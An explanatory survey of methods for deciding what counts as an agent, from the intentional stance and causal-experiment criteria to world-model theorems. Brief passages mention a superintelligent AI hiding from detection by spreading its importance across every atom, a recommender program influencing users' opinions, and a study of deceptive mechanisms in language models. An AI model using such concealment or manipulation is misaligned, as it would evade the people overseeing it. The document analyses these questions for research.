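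Limits on memory change both results. In a version of the absent-minded driver problem from game theory, a driver has to leave a motorway at the second exit but can't tell the exits apart or remember whether she has passed one. If she always turns off, she leaves too early, and if she never does, she misses the exit. Her best policy is to turn off with probability 1/2 at each exit, which succeeds a quarter of the time. McGregor and colleagues use the problem to show that, for a system without memory, a random policy can be better than any other, and that a description of such a system need not include beliefs that update in the usual way.

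The companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025), questions whether the approach of Orseau and colleagues can distinguish agents from other systems even in principle. This seems too strong. Orseau and colleagues ask how well a limited set of goals predicts the behaviour, not whether some goal fits it. The theorem shows that the limits are essential, but not that a comparison within them is useless. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that they have no way yet to say which descriptions are better than others, but they expect that it would rarely help in real cases to say that an agent believes any departure from its actual behaviour would make it fail to achieve its goal.

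In *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022), Biehl and Virgo check whether a system's internal states could consistently represent beliefs about an environment it cannot fully observe, and whether the system acts optimally on those beliefs. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is the standard mathematical model of decision-making in such an environment. This check is stricter than one based on behaviour alone because it also considers the system's internal states, but it requires someone to specify the problem the system is supposed to be solving.

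### Whether agency depends on the observer

Each of these methods requires someone to choose the goals, devices or problems it considers. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that no method could avoid this. They divide the conditions proposed by Barandiaran and colleagues into four, and claim that each depends on an arbitrary choice. Together, the four choices make up a reference frame.

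- **Boundary.** We can treat a person using a stick as an agent with or without the stick. Similarly, we can include all the layers of a neural network in an agent, or treat the earlier layers as part of its environment.
- **Source of action.** A wrecking ball knocks down a wall, so the wall does not seem to be the source of its own fall. But whether a causal model supports this kind of judgement depends on which variables we put in it.
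- **Goal.** We could say that a rock wants to convince everyone that it is a rock. To exclude this, we need a principle that separates meaningful goals from meaningless ones.
- **Adaptation.** A policy that always gives the same output for the same input adapts if any change in output counts as adaptation. It doesn't if adapting means changing the policy.

The examples show convincingly that people have to make these choices, but not that the choices are arbitrary. Whether a lake is frozen also depends on where we think the lake ends and how much ice we require, but in the middle of a hard winter every sensible choice gives the same answer. Similarly, every sensible choice may classify a cat as an agent, in which case disagreement about thermostats would show only that thermostats are borderline cases.

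The comparison with physics is also incomplete. A car's speed depends on the frame of reference, but physicists have an exact rule for converting speeds between frames, and observers in every frame agree about whether two cars collide. Abel and colleagues have not yet defined their frames mathematically or proved their main claim, so it is unclear whether anything about agency stays the same in all frames.

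Kagan and colleagues object, in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, that agency would then be a property of a perspective instead of the system, and would no longer be objective. But a property can be relative and still be objective. For example, chocolate is poisonous to dogs in amounts that are harmless to people. Likewise, anyone who repeats the calculation by Orseau and colleagues with the same sets of agents and devices will get the same probability.

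This reply only partly succeeds. When we ask whether something is poisonous, we know which species we mean, but nobody has said which frame we mean when we ask whether something is an agent. Abel and colleagues mention that we might choose the frame that gives the best predictions or explanations, as Dennett's work suggests. However, the best frame for a person might not be the best for a Martian who could calculate much faster.

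Kagan and colleagues also object to relying on behaviour because what a system does on one occasion can be a poor guide to what it is able to do. The best poker player at a table, for example, may lose because of bad cards. This is a good reason not to judge a system by a single run, but it is a weaker objection to McGregor and colleagues, whose theorist knows what the system would do in any situation. Kagan and colleagues also mention agents that try to keep visiting a wide range of states and actions. These can perform as well as agents that maximise a reward, but their behaviour is far more varied. A method that tests for the efficient pursuit of one goal might treat this variety as noise and fail to identify them as agents.

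### Tests by interaction

Another approach is to examine how a system and other agents affect each other. Huhns and Singh, in *A Multiagent Treatment of Agenthood*, propose testing a program by adding a second copy and checking whether the first changes its behaviour. A slowdown caused by sharing a processor does not count. The copies must behave as if they recognise each other, though they need not communicate.

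For example, the Distributed Vehicle Monitoring Testbed is a group of programs that use sensors to track vehicles. Adding a program helps the others confirm real vehicles and discard false ones, so these programs pass. Two copies of a simple web search program would find the same documents and give the user everything twice, so that program fails. Spreadsheets and the background programs that deliver email also fail.

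To make the test more exact, Huhns and Singh compare everything that could happen with one copy and with two. A difference counts only if a change in the environment alone could not have caused it. If we put a second thermostat and heater in a room, the first thermostat will turn its heater off sooner, but it would do the same on a warm day, so it fails the test.

A bacterium that responds to chemical signals from its neighbours is a harder case, since an experimenter could add the chemical without adding any neighbours. Huhns and Singh assume that the environment cannot fake the presence of other agents. But we can apply this assumption only if we know what would count as a fake agent, which requires already having some idea of what an agent is.

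The test can also miss agents that ignore their own kind. Huhns and Singh partly deal with this in a second version, which uses two different systems and requires each to change its behaviour because of the other. A fox and a hare would pass together even if each ignored its own kind. But an agent that ignored everyone would still fail, however well it pursued its goals. Two wireless routers that switched channels to avoid interfering with each other would probably pass. Huhns and Singh say that their test need not be necessary or sufficient for agency, but also that a program that fails it is not an agent. The web search example supports only the weaker claim, because the program's failure to notice its copy is little evidence of how it deals with everything else.

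Stuart Armstrong, in *Detecting agents and subagents*, identifies agents by their importance to another agent. He doubts there is an easy way to find agents in general, since someone could hide one in the natural movements of the solar system. He aims to find superintelligent AI systems that have a large effect on the world. He imagines giving an agent that wants to gather resources a complete description of the world at one moment. This agent can pass only a little of the information to a copy of itself that can act. It would almost certainly mention a powerful rival. Alternatively, we could ask which part of the world the first agent would most like to change.

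Armstrong also suggests tracking importance over time. If it suddenly falls in one place and rises in another, a powerful agent may have created a second agent there. An agent might try to hide by making its behaviour depend on the position of every atom in the solar system, which would make every atom important. Armstrong proposes imagining the world without that agent. If the atoms would then no longer be important, their importance came from the agent.

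This method would miss weak agents, and Armstrong says it should never pick out a good satisficer, an agent that stops once it has achieved enough. It would also pick out things that are not agents, such as an asteroid about to hit the Earth. One reader commented that it defines powerful things rather than agents. Armstrong accepts that it doesn't identify agents exactly, but points out that anything it wrongly identifies must also be very important. That may be good enough for his purpose, but not for identifying bacteria as agents. The results also depend on what the imaginary agent wants, so someone again has to choose a frame.

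The philosopher Philip Pettit holds that a group of people is an agent only if it is organised to act flexibly as its goals require and its members knowingly accept the guidance of a spokesperson or of a voice that they construct together. Such a group can make commitments to others and honour them.

A voting procedure is one way to construct such a voice, but adding up votes is not always enough. Suppose a committee of three has agreed to fund a project only if it is both useful and affordable.

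| Member | Useful? | Affordable? | Fund it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second | Yes | No | No |
| Third | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Most members of a three-person committee might think a project is useful, and most might think it is affordable, but most might still vote against funding it. If the committee reported all three results, others could not rely on what it said. If it instead let the votes on the first two questions settle the third, it would fund a project that two of its members oppose, and it would have a view of its own that differs from theirs.

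Pettit's conditions allow a well-run company to be an agent but exclude a crowd, even if everyone in it is running towards the same exit. They also exclude an ant colony, although it can respond flexibly to floods and food shortages, because ants presumably do not knowingly accept anyone's guidance. Orseau and colleagues' method might count the colony as an agent if a simple goal predicted its behaviour well.

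Townsend (2013), in *Being and Becoming in the Theory of Group Agency*, raises a puzzle about how a group agent could begin. According to Pettit, individuals become a group agent by undertaking to reason together. But it is hard to see how a group could undertake anything unless it was already an agent. Perhaps the founders could do this as individuals, by each signing an agreement, and the group would become an agent only when it began to act on decisions made through its procedures.

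## Criteria based on causal experiments

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects on the world. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit is an agent by this criterion, because it would charge a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, although "it wants to stop the water" might seem to explain its behaviour well. If the pipe had been wider, the rock would have been the same size and water would have flowed past it.

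Kenton and colleagues offer this criterion as an elaboration of the intentional stance, or an alternative to it. They claim that, unlike the calculation by Orseau and colleagues, it doesn't count the rock as an agent, and it works for a system that makes a single yes-or-no decision, whose behaviour is already so simple that no goal could give a shorter description of it. The disadvantage is that watching a system isn't enough to apply the criterion. We have to change the world around the system, or know what would happen if we did.

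### Interventions and mechanisms

Intervening on a variable means setting its value from outside instead of only observing it. A barometer's needle usually falls before a storm, but pushing the needle down does not cause one. In a causal graph, an arrow from A to B means that B can change when we intervene on A and hold every other variable fixed.

Kenton and colleagues divide variables into two kinds. Object variables describe what happens on a particular occasion, such as which way a mouse runs. Mechanism variables describe how each object variable depends on its direct causes. The mechanism variable for the direction the mouse runs is the mouse's policy.

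Kenton and colleagues use "policy" more narrowly than the earlier sections do. Their policies cover one trial at a time, so a mouse can learn from earlier trials and adopt a new policy. If a policy covered everything a system would do after every possible history, no experience could change it, because the policy would already include the system's response to that experience.

We can intervene on either kind of variable. If we pick up the mouse on one trial and put it down on the left, we change an object variable, and the mouse has no chance to adapt its policy. Making the floor more slippery on every trial changes a mechanism variable, which the mouse can learn about and respond to.

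### A mouse on ice

Kenton and colleagues' main example has three squares in a row. A mouse starts in the middle and chooses left or right without knowing where the cheese is on that trial. Because the floor is icy, it reaches the side it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

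(0.75 × 0.9) + (0.25 × 0.1) = 0.7,

and if it chooses left, the chance is 0.3. A mouse that has learned this will choose right. We can then change how its choices lead to cheese and give it time to learn again.

| Chance of reaching the chosen side | Chance that the cheese is on the right | Chance of cheese if it chooses right | Chance of cheese if it chooses left | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
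| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.3 | Right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | Right |

Moving the cheese changes the mouse's policy, and so does changing the ice. The last row shows why we should change one thing at a time. If we changed both at once, the mouse would go on choosing right, and we might wrongly conclude that it doesn't adapt. The experiments reveal this graph, with mechanism variables above and object variables below:

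```
    +---------------------------------------------+
    |                                             |
    v                                             |
  policy <------------- slipperiness       cheese placement
    |                        |                    |
    v                        v                    v
direction -------------> position --------> cheese or not
```

The two arrows into the policy show that the mouse adapts, but not what it adapts for. It might care about its position in itself, rather than only as a means of getting cheese. To find out, we can give the mouse cheese half the time wherever it ends up. If it only wants cheese, it then has no reason to respond to changes in the ice. We can't run the same test on the cheese, because nothing in the model depends on whether the mouse gets it.

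We also need to check that the mouse responds because of what its choice achieves. If we make its final position random, whichever way it chooses, a mouse that pursues cheese will stop responding to changes in where the cheese tends to be. By contrast, the smell of cheese will still be stronger on the side where the cheese usually is, even if the smell affects nothing else.

Kenton and colleagues call a link between mechanisms terminal if it remains when we cut the supposed goal off from its effects but disappears when we cut the supposed decision off from its effects. In this example, only the link from cheese placement to policy is terminal.

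### From experiments to agents

Kenton and colleagues turn this reasoning into three algorithms:

1. **Mechanised causal graph discovery** takes in the results of interventions on the object and mechanism variables. For each pair of variables, it checks whether changing one affects the other while all the rest stay fixed. It returns a causal graph with the terminal links marked.
2. **Agency identification** takes in that graph. It labels a variable as a decision if a terminal link leads into its mechanism, and as a utility, meaning something an agent values for its own sake, if a terminal link leads out of its mechanism. Decisions and utilities that terminal links join belong to the same agent. It returns a game graph, which shows the agents, their decisions and their goals.
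3. **Mechanism identification** works in the opposite direction. It takes in a game graph and returns the mechanised causal graph that should go with it.

If no mechanism responds to any other, the second algorithm reports no agents. Kenton and colleagues prove that the first two algorithms together return exactly the right game graph under five assumptions:

1. Each agent's decisions and goals form one connected group, which it shares with no other agent.
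2. Agents respond optimally to every intervention and to each other.
3. When several policies are equally good, an agent chooses between them in a fixed order of preference.
4. Only the mechanisms of decisions have terminal links leading into them.
5. Experimenters can make each variable depend on its direct causes in any way they like, and agents can learn that they have done so.

Kenton and colleagues consider the first assumption the most restrictive. It fails when a robot and the person it helps have the same goal, and the second algorithm then merges them into one agent. It also fails when an agent's choice affects its goal only by influencing someone else's policy. For example, the algorithm would miss the decision of a shopkeeper who neither gains nor loses by prosecuting a thief, but whose known policy of prosecuting deters theft.

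The second and fourth assumptions seem at least as troublesome. No animal responds optimally to everything, as the second requires. Under the fourth, only an agent's decision adapts for the sake of its consequences, which is close to the claim that the criterion is sufficient for agency. The proof therefore shows that the algorithms apply the definition correctly, not that everything they identify is an agent. Without the full set of assumptions, the second algorithm can still find a decision if the model includes something the agent cares about and the interventions give the agent a reason to change its policy, but it may also produce false positives.

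The method can correct mistakes even as a thought experiment. Researchers had previously analysed a program that recommends content to maximise the clicks predicted by a model of the user. They concluded that the program had no incentive to change the user's opinions, since its success did not depend on what the actual user did. But if engineers built the model from past clicks, its predictions would change when people started to respond differently to recommendations, and so would the program's policy. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the program can then count as influencing people in a goal-directed way.

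### Thermostats, trained networks and their makers

Suppose someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room. An ordinary thermostat will still switch it on when the room is cold and keep it on as the room gets colder. Kenton and colleagues do not count the thermostat as an agent because it does not adapt to the change. However, its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat and the process that created it together count as an agent.

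They reach the same conclusion about most neural networks trained by trial and error. The network will learn a different policy if the environment changes before training, but its policy stays the same if the environment changes afterwards, when its weights are frozen. The training process is therefore part of an agent, but the trained network is generally not an agent by itself.

The criterion may exclude a single bacterium for the same reason it excludes the thermostat. If the bacterium's flagella started to push it the wrong way, it would probably keep swimming away from its food, though its descendants might evolve to do better. Barandiaran and colleagues would count its exclusion as a false negative.

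A network with frozen weights can sometimes adapt. Suppose it can remember earlier trials, and after its controls are reversed it detects the error and starts pressing the opposite buttons. Its weights haven't changed, but its policy for the next trial has, so it should pass the test. A lookup table that reproduced the network's behaviour would also pass, so this criterion, like those based on behaviour, can't distinguish the two unless we consider how they came to exist.

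Kenton and colleagues think that we should often consider how a system was created, because simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them. But then two identical objects can receive different verdicts, and examining the objects could not reveal why. For example, lightning could strike a scrapyard and happen to assemble a perfect copy of a factory-made thermostat. The factory's thermostat belongs to a larger system that would have adapted its design if heaters worked differently, whereas the lightning would have left the parts in the same arrangement.

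A system's origin matters less if the system adapts by itself. If lightning assembled a perfect copy of a person, she would change her plans on learning that they would fail, so she would be an agent despite her origin. Likewise, a hand-written program can be an agent by itself if it adapts while running. If it follows fixed rules, it qualifies only together with its programmer, who would have written different rules if the world were different.

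Including the creator also makes the criterion much looser. If a plumber chose the rock because it fitted the pipe, she would have chosen a bigger one for a wider pipe. The rock and the plumber together then meet the criterion, just as the thermostat and its designer do. This is a reasonable way to detect that an agent was involved, but it doesn't show that the rock is the agent.

### Objections and replies

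Ryan Carey, who had worked on causal models of agents with Tom Everitt, one of the paper's authors, raised several objections in the comments on Kenton's forum post *Discovering Agents* (2022). He agrees that the definition works once someone has divided the variables into objects and mechanisms. But a physical system does not come with this division, and he doubts that there is always a correct one. For example, it is unclear whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy, or whether an ant's decision to fight comes from a representation of a desire to save its queen. Carey concludes that the paper does more to show how hard it is to identify agents than to show how to identify them.

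Everitt replied that a reflex would be different if humans had evolved in a different world, so it reflects a decision by evolution, much as a thermostat inherits its agency from its designers. He thinks the same of the ant. He distinguishes such cases from "proper agents", which are agents in themselves. Humans qualify because they can adapt to a new environment without evolving again. This distinction helps classify reflexes, but saying that evolution makes decisions stretches the meaning of "decision" considerably.

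He also pointed out that when the same situation keeps recurring, the division into objects and mechanisms can come from the repetition. Take a program that repeatedly chooses between slot machines:

1. Its policy in the second round depends on what it chose in the first round and how much it won.
2. If we leave the first round's choice and winnings out of the graph, their influence appears as a direct link from how the machines pay out to the program's policy.
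3. If we then merge the mechanisms of the two rounds, we get a mechanised causal graph, and the second algorithm correctly identifies the program's choice as a decision.

This answer works well for animals in repeated trials and for networks in training, but less well for one-time decisions, such as whether to emigrate. People can also change their policy halfway through a round after a single surprise, so that events in a round affect the mechanism during that same round.

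Another objection is that the algorithms don't model learning. They assume that agents have already found the best response to each intervention. In the mouse example, the experimenter has to wait until the mouse has finished learning, and if she stops too early, she may conclude that it isn't an agent. If she waits for thousands of generations, an evolving species may count as an agent even though no individual in it adapts.

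MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, who include several of the original authors, respond to this problem in *Agency from a causal perspective* by treating adaptation as a matter of degree. They suggest measuring how quickly and how well a system adapts to interventions of different durations. For example, a person who feels cold puts on a coat, while a species may evolve thicker fur over many generations. They also borrow Dennett's distinction between adapting through evolution, experience, planning and learning from others. They think language models probably belong in the last group, since people can teach them some things in a prompt. This approach is more informative than a yes-or-no test, but it does not specify how much adaptation is enough for agency.

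The results also depend on which variables the modeller includes, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledge. Leaving variables out of the mouse example shows this.

| Variables in the model | Labelled as the decision | Labelled as the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Direction, position, cheese | Direction | Cheese |
| Direction, position | Direction | Position |
| Position, cheese | Position | Cheese |
| Direction | None | None |

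The first three results are fairly harmless, since something is in fact adapting in each case. Kenton and colleagues give a stranger example with a thermometer. If the model includes the designer's blueprint, the algorithm identifies the blueprint as the decision. If the model includes only the thermometer and whether its readings are correct, the algorithm identifies the thermometer as a decision, with correct readings as its goal. They consider this reasonable because somebody decided to make the thermometer. But a person who ran the algorithm without knowing about the designer might easily conclude that the thermometer was an agent.

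The level of detail in a model can also change how many agents it contains. Learning programs are commonly designed with an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which predicts the rewards of those actions. A detailed model of such a program contains two agents, because the actor's goal is to follow the critic's advice and the critic's goal is to predict accurately. A coarser model of the same program contains one agent, whose goal is to get reward.

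Kenton expects that such changes of detail will not usually affect whether a system contains any agency at all, although he has no results to show this. Abel and colleagues disagree, claiming that one plausible set of causal variables sometimes reveals an agent when another does not. A serious case is a moving agent in a model whose variables are fixed places. As with Markov blankets, someone has to define variables that follow the agent before the algorithms can find it. The last row of the table is not such a case, because any sensible model of a mouse's choices would include their consequences.

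The number of experiments is also a practical obstacle. Kenton roughly estimated that the time needed grows with the square of the number of variables. The number of pairs does grow at that rate, but the basic procedure also tries every setting of the other variables before it rules out a link between a pair. With twenty variables of two values each, this means about 260,000 settings for a single pair. Faster procedures exist, but they need further assumptions. Everitt considers the practicality of the algorithms almost irrelevant, because he thinks the main value of the work is to clarify concepts. That is a fair defence of the definition, but it does little to make the method practical for detecting agents.

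### Extending the idea to real systems

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) object that the original method requires people to label the mechanisms by hand and gives only a yes-or-no answer. Their alternative measures how much better a goal predicts a system's decisions than random guessing does. It allows for imperfect agents by considering every level of skill at pursuing the goal.

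In MacDermott and colleagues' version of the mouse example, the mouse sees which side the cheese is on. It scores ln 2, or about 0.69, if it always goes to the cheese, 0.19 if it goes there 80% of the time, and 0 if it moves at random. In a larger grid, they found that the best policy's score fell as they enlarged the target area, because reaching an easy target is weaker evidence of trying to reach it.

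This measure is easier to apply, but it lacks the main advantage of the causal definition. If we treated the rock's size as a decision, the rock would get the highest possible score for blocking the pipe, since its size is the best for doing so. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that interventions like those in the original method might separate true goals, which still predict behaviour when conditions change, from spurious ones, which predict it only in familiar conditions, but they leave this to future work.

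Richens and Everitt (2024) argue in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that a system can adapt well to a wide range of changes only if it has learned a causal model of its environment. One of their algorithms mixes two interventions in varying proportions and finds the point at which the system's best decision changes. For example, we could gradually move the cheese from one side to the other and see when an ideal mouse switches direction, which would reveal something about how its choices lead to cheese. If the result holds for real systems, their adaptive behaviour is also evidence about their internal models.

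More recent work has tested language models for related properties without using the original algorithms. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) tests models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI on tasks that combine several abilities. It measures how fully a model uses the abilities it has towards the goal it is given, so a model is not marked down for lacking an ability. Most of the models were not fully goal-directed by this measure. The causal definition does not distinguish between a system that fails to adapt because it does not have the outcome as a goal and one that fails because it is not able to recognise what has changed.

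*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) comes closer to a causal experiment, because it changes a language-model agent's environment in controlled ways. The agent coped with changes that left the task equally difficult, and with tasks that required it to reach one goal as a means to another. This is some evidence that its behaviour follows its goal instead of a memorised route. But irrelevant features that looked like goals also affected its behaviour, which suggests that the goal does not fully control it.

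*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) sets a stricter standard, under which an agent's behaviour must come from the system's own objective. Its experiments provide evidence about what causes language models to deceive when someone gives them a deceptive objective. But they do not show that such an objective ever arises from the model, and according to the paper, no known experiment on deceptive behaviour does. Kenton and colleagues' definition does not require the objective to be the system's own, because a system that changes its policy to achieve a goal someone else gave it still adapts to the consequences of its actions.

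## Criteria based on internal structure

Under the causal definition, a chess network and a lookup table that reproduces its play are either both agents or both non-agents. The same is true under any criterion based only on behaviour. Someone who thinks the network could be an agent but the table could not has to specify what must happen inside an agent.

### The lookup table

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds conversations by looking up its replies. Its programmers have stored every sensible conversation up to a certain length. Whatever someone types, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins like the current one and prints the next line. Block argued that the machine has no intelligence of its own, although its replies are as sensible as a person's. A table of chess moves that matches a chess-playing network's response to every sequence of moves raises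 the same doubt about agency, because the table has no model of the game, no goal of winning and no process that compares possible moves.

A complete table for long games would be impossible to build. With ten possible observations at each step, a table for a game of eighty steps would need about 10^80 rows, which is roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe.

So a system that does well through long and varied histories isn't using a complete table. But some tables are small enough to build. A table for noughts and crosses is easy to make, and chess programs already use tables that give the result of perfect play for positions with seven or fewer pieces. We also can't tell from its size whether the giant table would be an agent if it existed. Someone who thinks agents must plan will say that even the seven-piece table isn't one, however well it plays.

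Li (2026), in *On the Dynamics of Observation and Semantics*, argues that physical limits also affect what an agent must be like inside. Because its memory, computing power and energy are finite, it can't keep a complete copy of the world and has to treat many different observations as the same. Otherwise it would hardly ever see anything twice. If there are N equally likely observations, the chance of any repeat in T observations is about

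1 − exp(−T² / 2N).

For images of just 100 black or white pixels, N, the number of possible images, is about 10^30. If all were equally likely, the chance of a repeat among a billion images would be less than one in a trillion. Real images are not equally likely, so repeats are more common, but a table filled in from experience would still lack most of the rows it needed. This is a good reason to expect real agents to compress what they observe. Li's stronger claim, that the same limits make logic and language necessary, depends on a postulate about how complex a change of internal state can be.

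### The agent structure problem

*Behavior versus structure* compares the issue to sorting a list. Bubble sort repeatedly swaps neighbouring items that are in the wrong order, while quicksort splits the list into smaller and larger items and then sorts each part. They compute the same function, since both give the same result for every list, but they use different algorithms. If agency depends only on the function from histories to actions, the chess network and the table are either both agents or both non-agents. If it depends on the algorithm, one can be an agent and the other not, but to tell, we have to look inside them or find a reason why only certain algorithms could behave so well.

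The search for such a reason is called the agent structure problem. *Agent structure problem*, by Dovetail, a group that studies the theory of agents, describes it as a conjecture, not yet precise, that a system that behaves like an agent probably has an agent's structure. Scott Garrabrant wrote a short post about the idea in 2019, and it became better known when John Wentworth described his own version in *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* (2022).

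*Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* (2024) proposes that this structure has three parts. A world model starts out ignorant of which world the system is in and improves as observations arrive. A planning module, which might work by search, finds possible actions and uses the model to predict their outcomes. A representation of values then determines which outcome the system prefers. The post suggests looking for this structure as follows:

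1. Run many different policies in many different environments for t steps.
2. Discard any policy whose performance falls short of the ideal by more than δ.
3. Discard any policy whose description is longer than n.
4. Score the structure of the remaining policies from 0, perhaps for a lookup table, to 1 for an ideal agent.

The hope is that every remaining policy scores at least 1 − ε, where ε gets closer to 0 as the policies run longer and perform better. If so, we could work out a minimum amount of agent structure from a system's size, running time and performance, without looking inside it.

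The environments need to be varied because simple rules can do very well across similar ones. For example, a policy that always follows the left-hand wall will get out of any maze without loops, but it has no model of the maze. The limit on length excludes lookup tables. With only two possible observations at each step, a table for twenty steps has about a million rows, so a limit of a million bits would exclude tables for anything much longer. A short program could stay within the limit by generating the table first and then looking up its moves, but to generate the table it would have to compute what an agent would do, so the agent's structure would be somewhere in the program.

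The limit on description length must also be high enough to include at least one agent, so we need a rough idea of how long an agent's description is before we can set the limit. The limit also does not exclude policies that are neither tables nor agents. A large collection of rules of thumb might have a short enough description and do well in every environment we tried. Adding more environments would expose some of these collections, but nobody has shown that it would expose all of them.

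Comments on Wentworth's post mention two possible counterexamples. A nuclear bomb reliably affects distant things, though it leaves them in disorder instead of steering them to a narrow target. A virus reliably makes people cough without planning anything, but it succeeds only in human bodies, a narrow range of environments. This is a better reply than saying that something like an agent must have designed the virus, because natural selection produced it without a world model or a plan.

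The method can also miss agents. If part of a policy has its own goals but doesn't act on them during the test, it won't affect the policy's performance, so measuring performance won't reveal it.

The post calls this "still not a conjecture" because it does not define most of the quantities involved, including the score for structure. According to the post, a disproof would be as exciting as a proof. If the idea is roughly true, Dovetail expects behaviour to set a minimum on how agentic a system is. If it is false, some systems could perform reliably in many environments without being agents. Either way, we would still need another method to find the agent within the system. *Defining agents* suggests that this would probably involve finding where the system represents its world model and values.

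### Recovering a model of the world from behaviour

The 2024 post lists as one possible result that policies that perform well contain a model of their environment. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove a theorem of this kind in *General agents contain world models*. By "world model", they mean an approximation to the environment's transition probabilities, which are the probabilities that each action will lead from one state to another. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out that people use the term for many things, including video generators and learned simulators.

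The theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, that the probabilities of moving between states don't change over time, and that every state can be reached from every other. It also assumes that the agent observes the full state, acts without randomness and accepts goals as instructions. A goal can be a sequence of subgoals, or a choice between sequences. For example, a robot might have to either carry out all the steps of a repair or find an engineer and report the fault.

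To see how the proof works, suppose that a robot's attempts to open a stiff door succeed with probability 0.75. Its goal is either to press the left button and then open the door at most k times in ten attempts, or to press the right button and then open it more than k times. Since the robot can't change how often its attempts succeed, it should press the button that gives it the better chance of achieving the goal.

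| k | Chance of at most k successes | Chance of more than k | Best button |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.22 | 0.78 | Right |
| 7 | 0.47 | 0.53 | Right |
| 8 | 0.76 | 0.24 | Left |

If we ask an ideal robot about each value of k, it will switch buttons between 7 and 8. Even if we knew nothing about the door, we could infer from this that each attempt succeeds with a probability between about 0.74 and 0.84. With more attempts the range gets narrower, and by asking similar questions about every action in every state, we can recover the whole model.

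Real agents sometimes fail, so the theorem requires only that the agent's chance of achieving a goal is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, for every goal with up to n subgoals. If P is the true probability of a transition, the error in the recovered value is at most

√[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ].

For the door, with δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.065 if n is 101 and 0.0065 if n is 10,001. Even if the agent achieves only a tenth of the best possible chance of success, the error with n = 10,001 is at most 0.019. The bound is much less useful for rare events. If an event has probability 0.001, then with n = 101 and δ = 0.1 the recovered value could be wrong by 0.0047, so a fairly good agent might not represent the event as possible.

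Richens and colleagues also tested a simplified version of the procedure on agents trained in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. All of the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The procedure still recovered fairly accurate models, and the average error fell as the goals got longer, at about the rate the theorem would suggest. This is encouraging, although the environment was tiny.

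The theorem does not apply to agents that pursue only immediate goals. Such an agent can act optimally by knowing which action is most likely to work, without knowing how likely. Richens and colleagues prove that its choices put no useful limits on the probabilities. The procedure also doesn't work on a bacterium or a chess network that plays only to win, because neither accepts new goals. A system can also have a world model without being an agent, as a weather forecasting program does. The theorem therefore gives a necessary condition for a certain kind of general agent, not a criterion for agency.

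### Whether a lookup table escapes the theorem

The proof uses only the policy, so it applies to a lookup table as much as to a network. Suppose a table has a row for every combination of goal and history and performs as well as the theorem requires. We can query it about the door in the same way and recover the same probabilities from its outputs.

A printed tide table contains enough information to work out the length of the lunar month, but no process in it represents the moon. Richens and colleagues likewise say their theorem shows that a policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses one to plan. Their claim that an agent must have learned its model fits a network better than the table, which somebody else could have filled in. So the theorem provides the first of the three parts in the agent structure problem, the world model, only in the sense that the policy contains the information.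 It provides no planning module, and it takes the goals as given.

Even so, this result is stronger than the good regulator theorem of 1970, which many people cite as proof that anything that controls a system must be a model of it. Richens and colleagues point out that the older theorem shows only that, under strong assumptions, the controller must act without randomness. A controller that did the same thing in every state could meet that condition.

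To find out whether a system uses its model, we have to look inside it. Researchers can train a second program, called a probe, to read the state of a board game from a network's internal activity. They can then alter that activity to represent a different position and see whether the network moves as if the board had changed. If it does, that is good evidence that the representation guides its play. A lookup table has no such representation to alter. However, a powerful probe might compute the position itself, making it unclear whether the model was in the network or the probe.

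*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act randomly and can't see the whole state. For random agents, δ has to be less than 1/2. A robot that tossed a coin to choose a button would always have at least half of the best possible chance of success, but we could learn nothing about the door from its choices. Cifuentes also shows that goals with only two alternatives are enough to recover the model, so the agent doesn't have to be as general as the original theorem assumed.

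His proof shows how little an agent needs to do with its model. The best policy in the proof makes one sensible choice at the first step and then moves at random. Because there is no deadline, random movement eventually produces every attempt the goal requires. An agent that can't see where it is may even achieve its goal without knowing it. Cifuentes notes that the result might be false if agents were penalized for being slow. It does fail if we state the goals in terms of what the agent observes. For example, if every state looks the same, an agent can be perfect at such goals without knowing anything about how the states change.

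### Three classes of information processing

Instead of asking what a system represents, we can ask how it processes its input. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, by Kagan and colleagues, divides systems into three classes. I is the input, R is the output, and ε is random noise:

```
Class I:    R(t) = α(t) I(t) + ε(t)

Class II:   R(t) = T[I(t)] + ε(t)

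Class III:  R_t     = T_t[I_t] + ε_t
            T_(t+1) = G(T_t, R_t)
```

A Class I system, such as an ordinary resistor, passes on its input, changed only by noise and a gain α, which may vary over time but doesn't depend on the input. A Class II system applies a transformation T that can change the input in kind, so that it can't be recovered from the output. The system may also have a memory, but T stays the same. In a Class III system, the output also affects the transformation through a rule G, so the system's activity changes how it processes later inputs. Kagan and colleagues consider membership in Class III necessary for agency.

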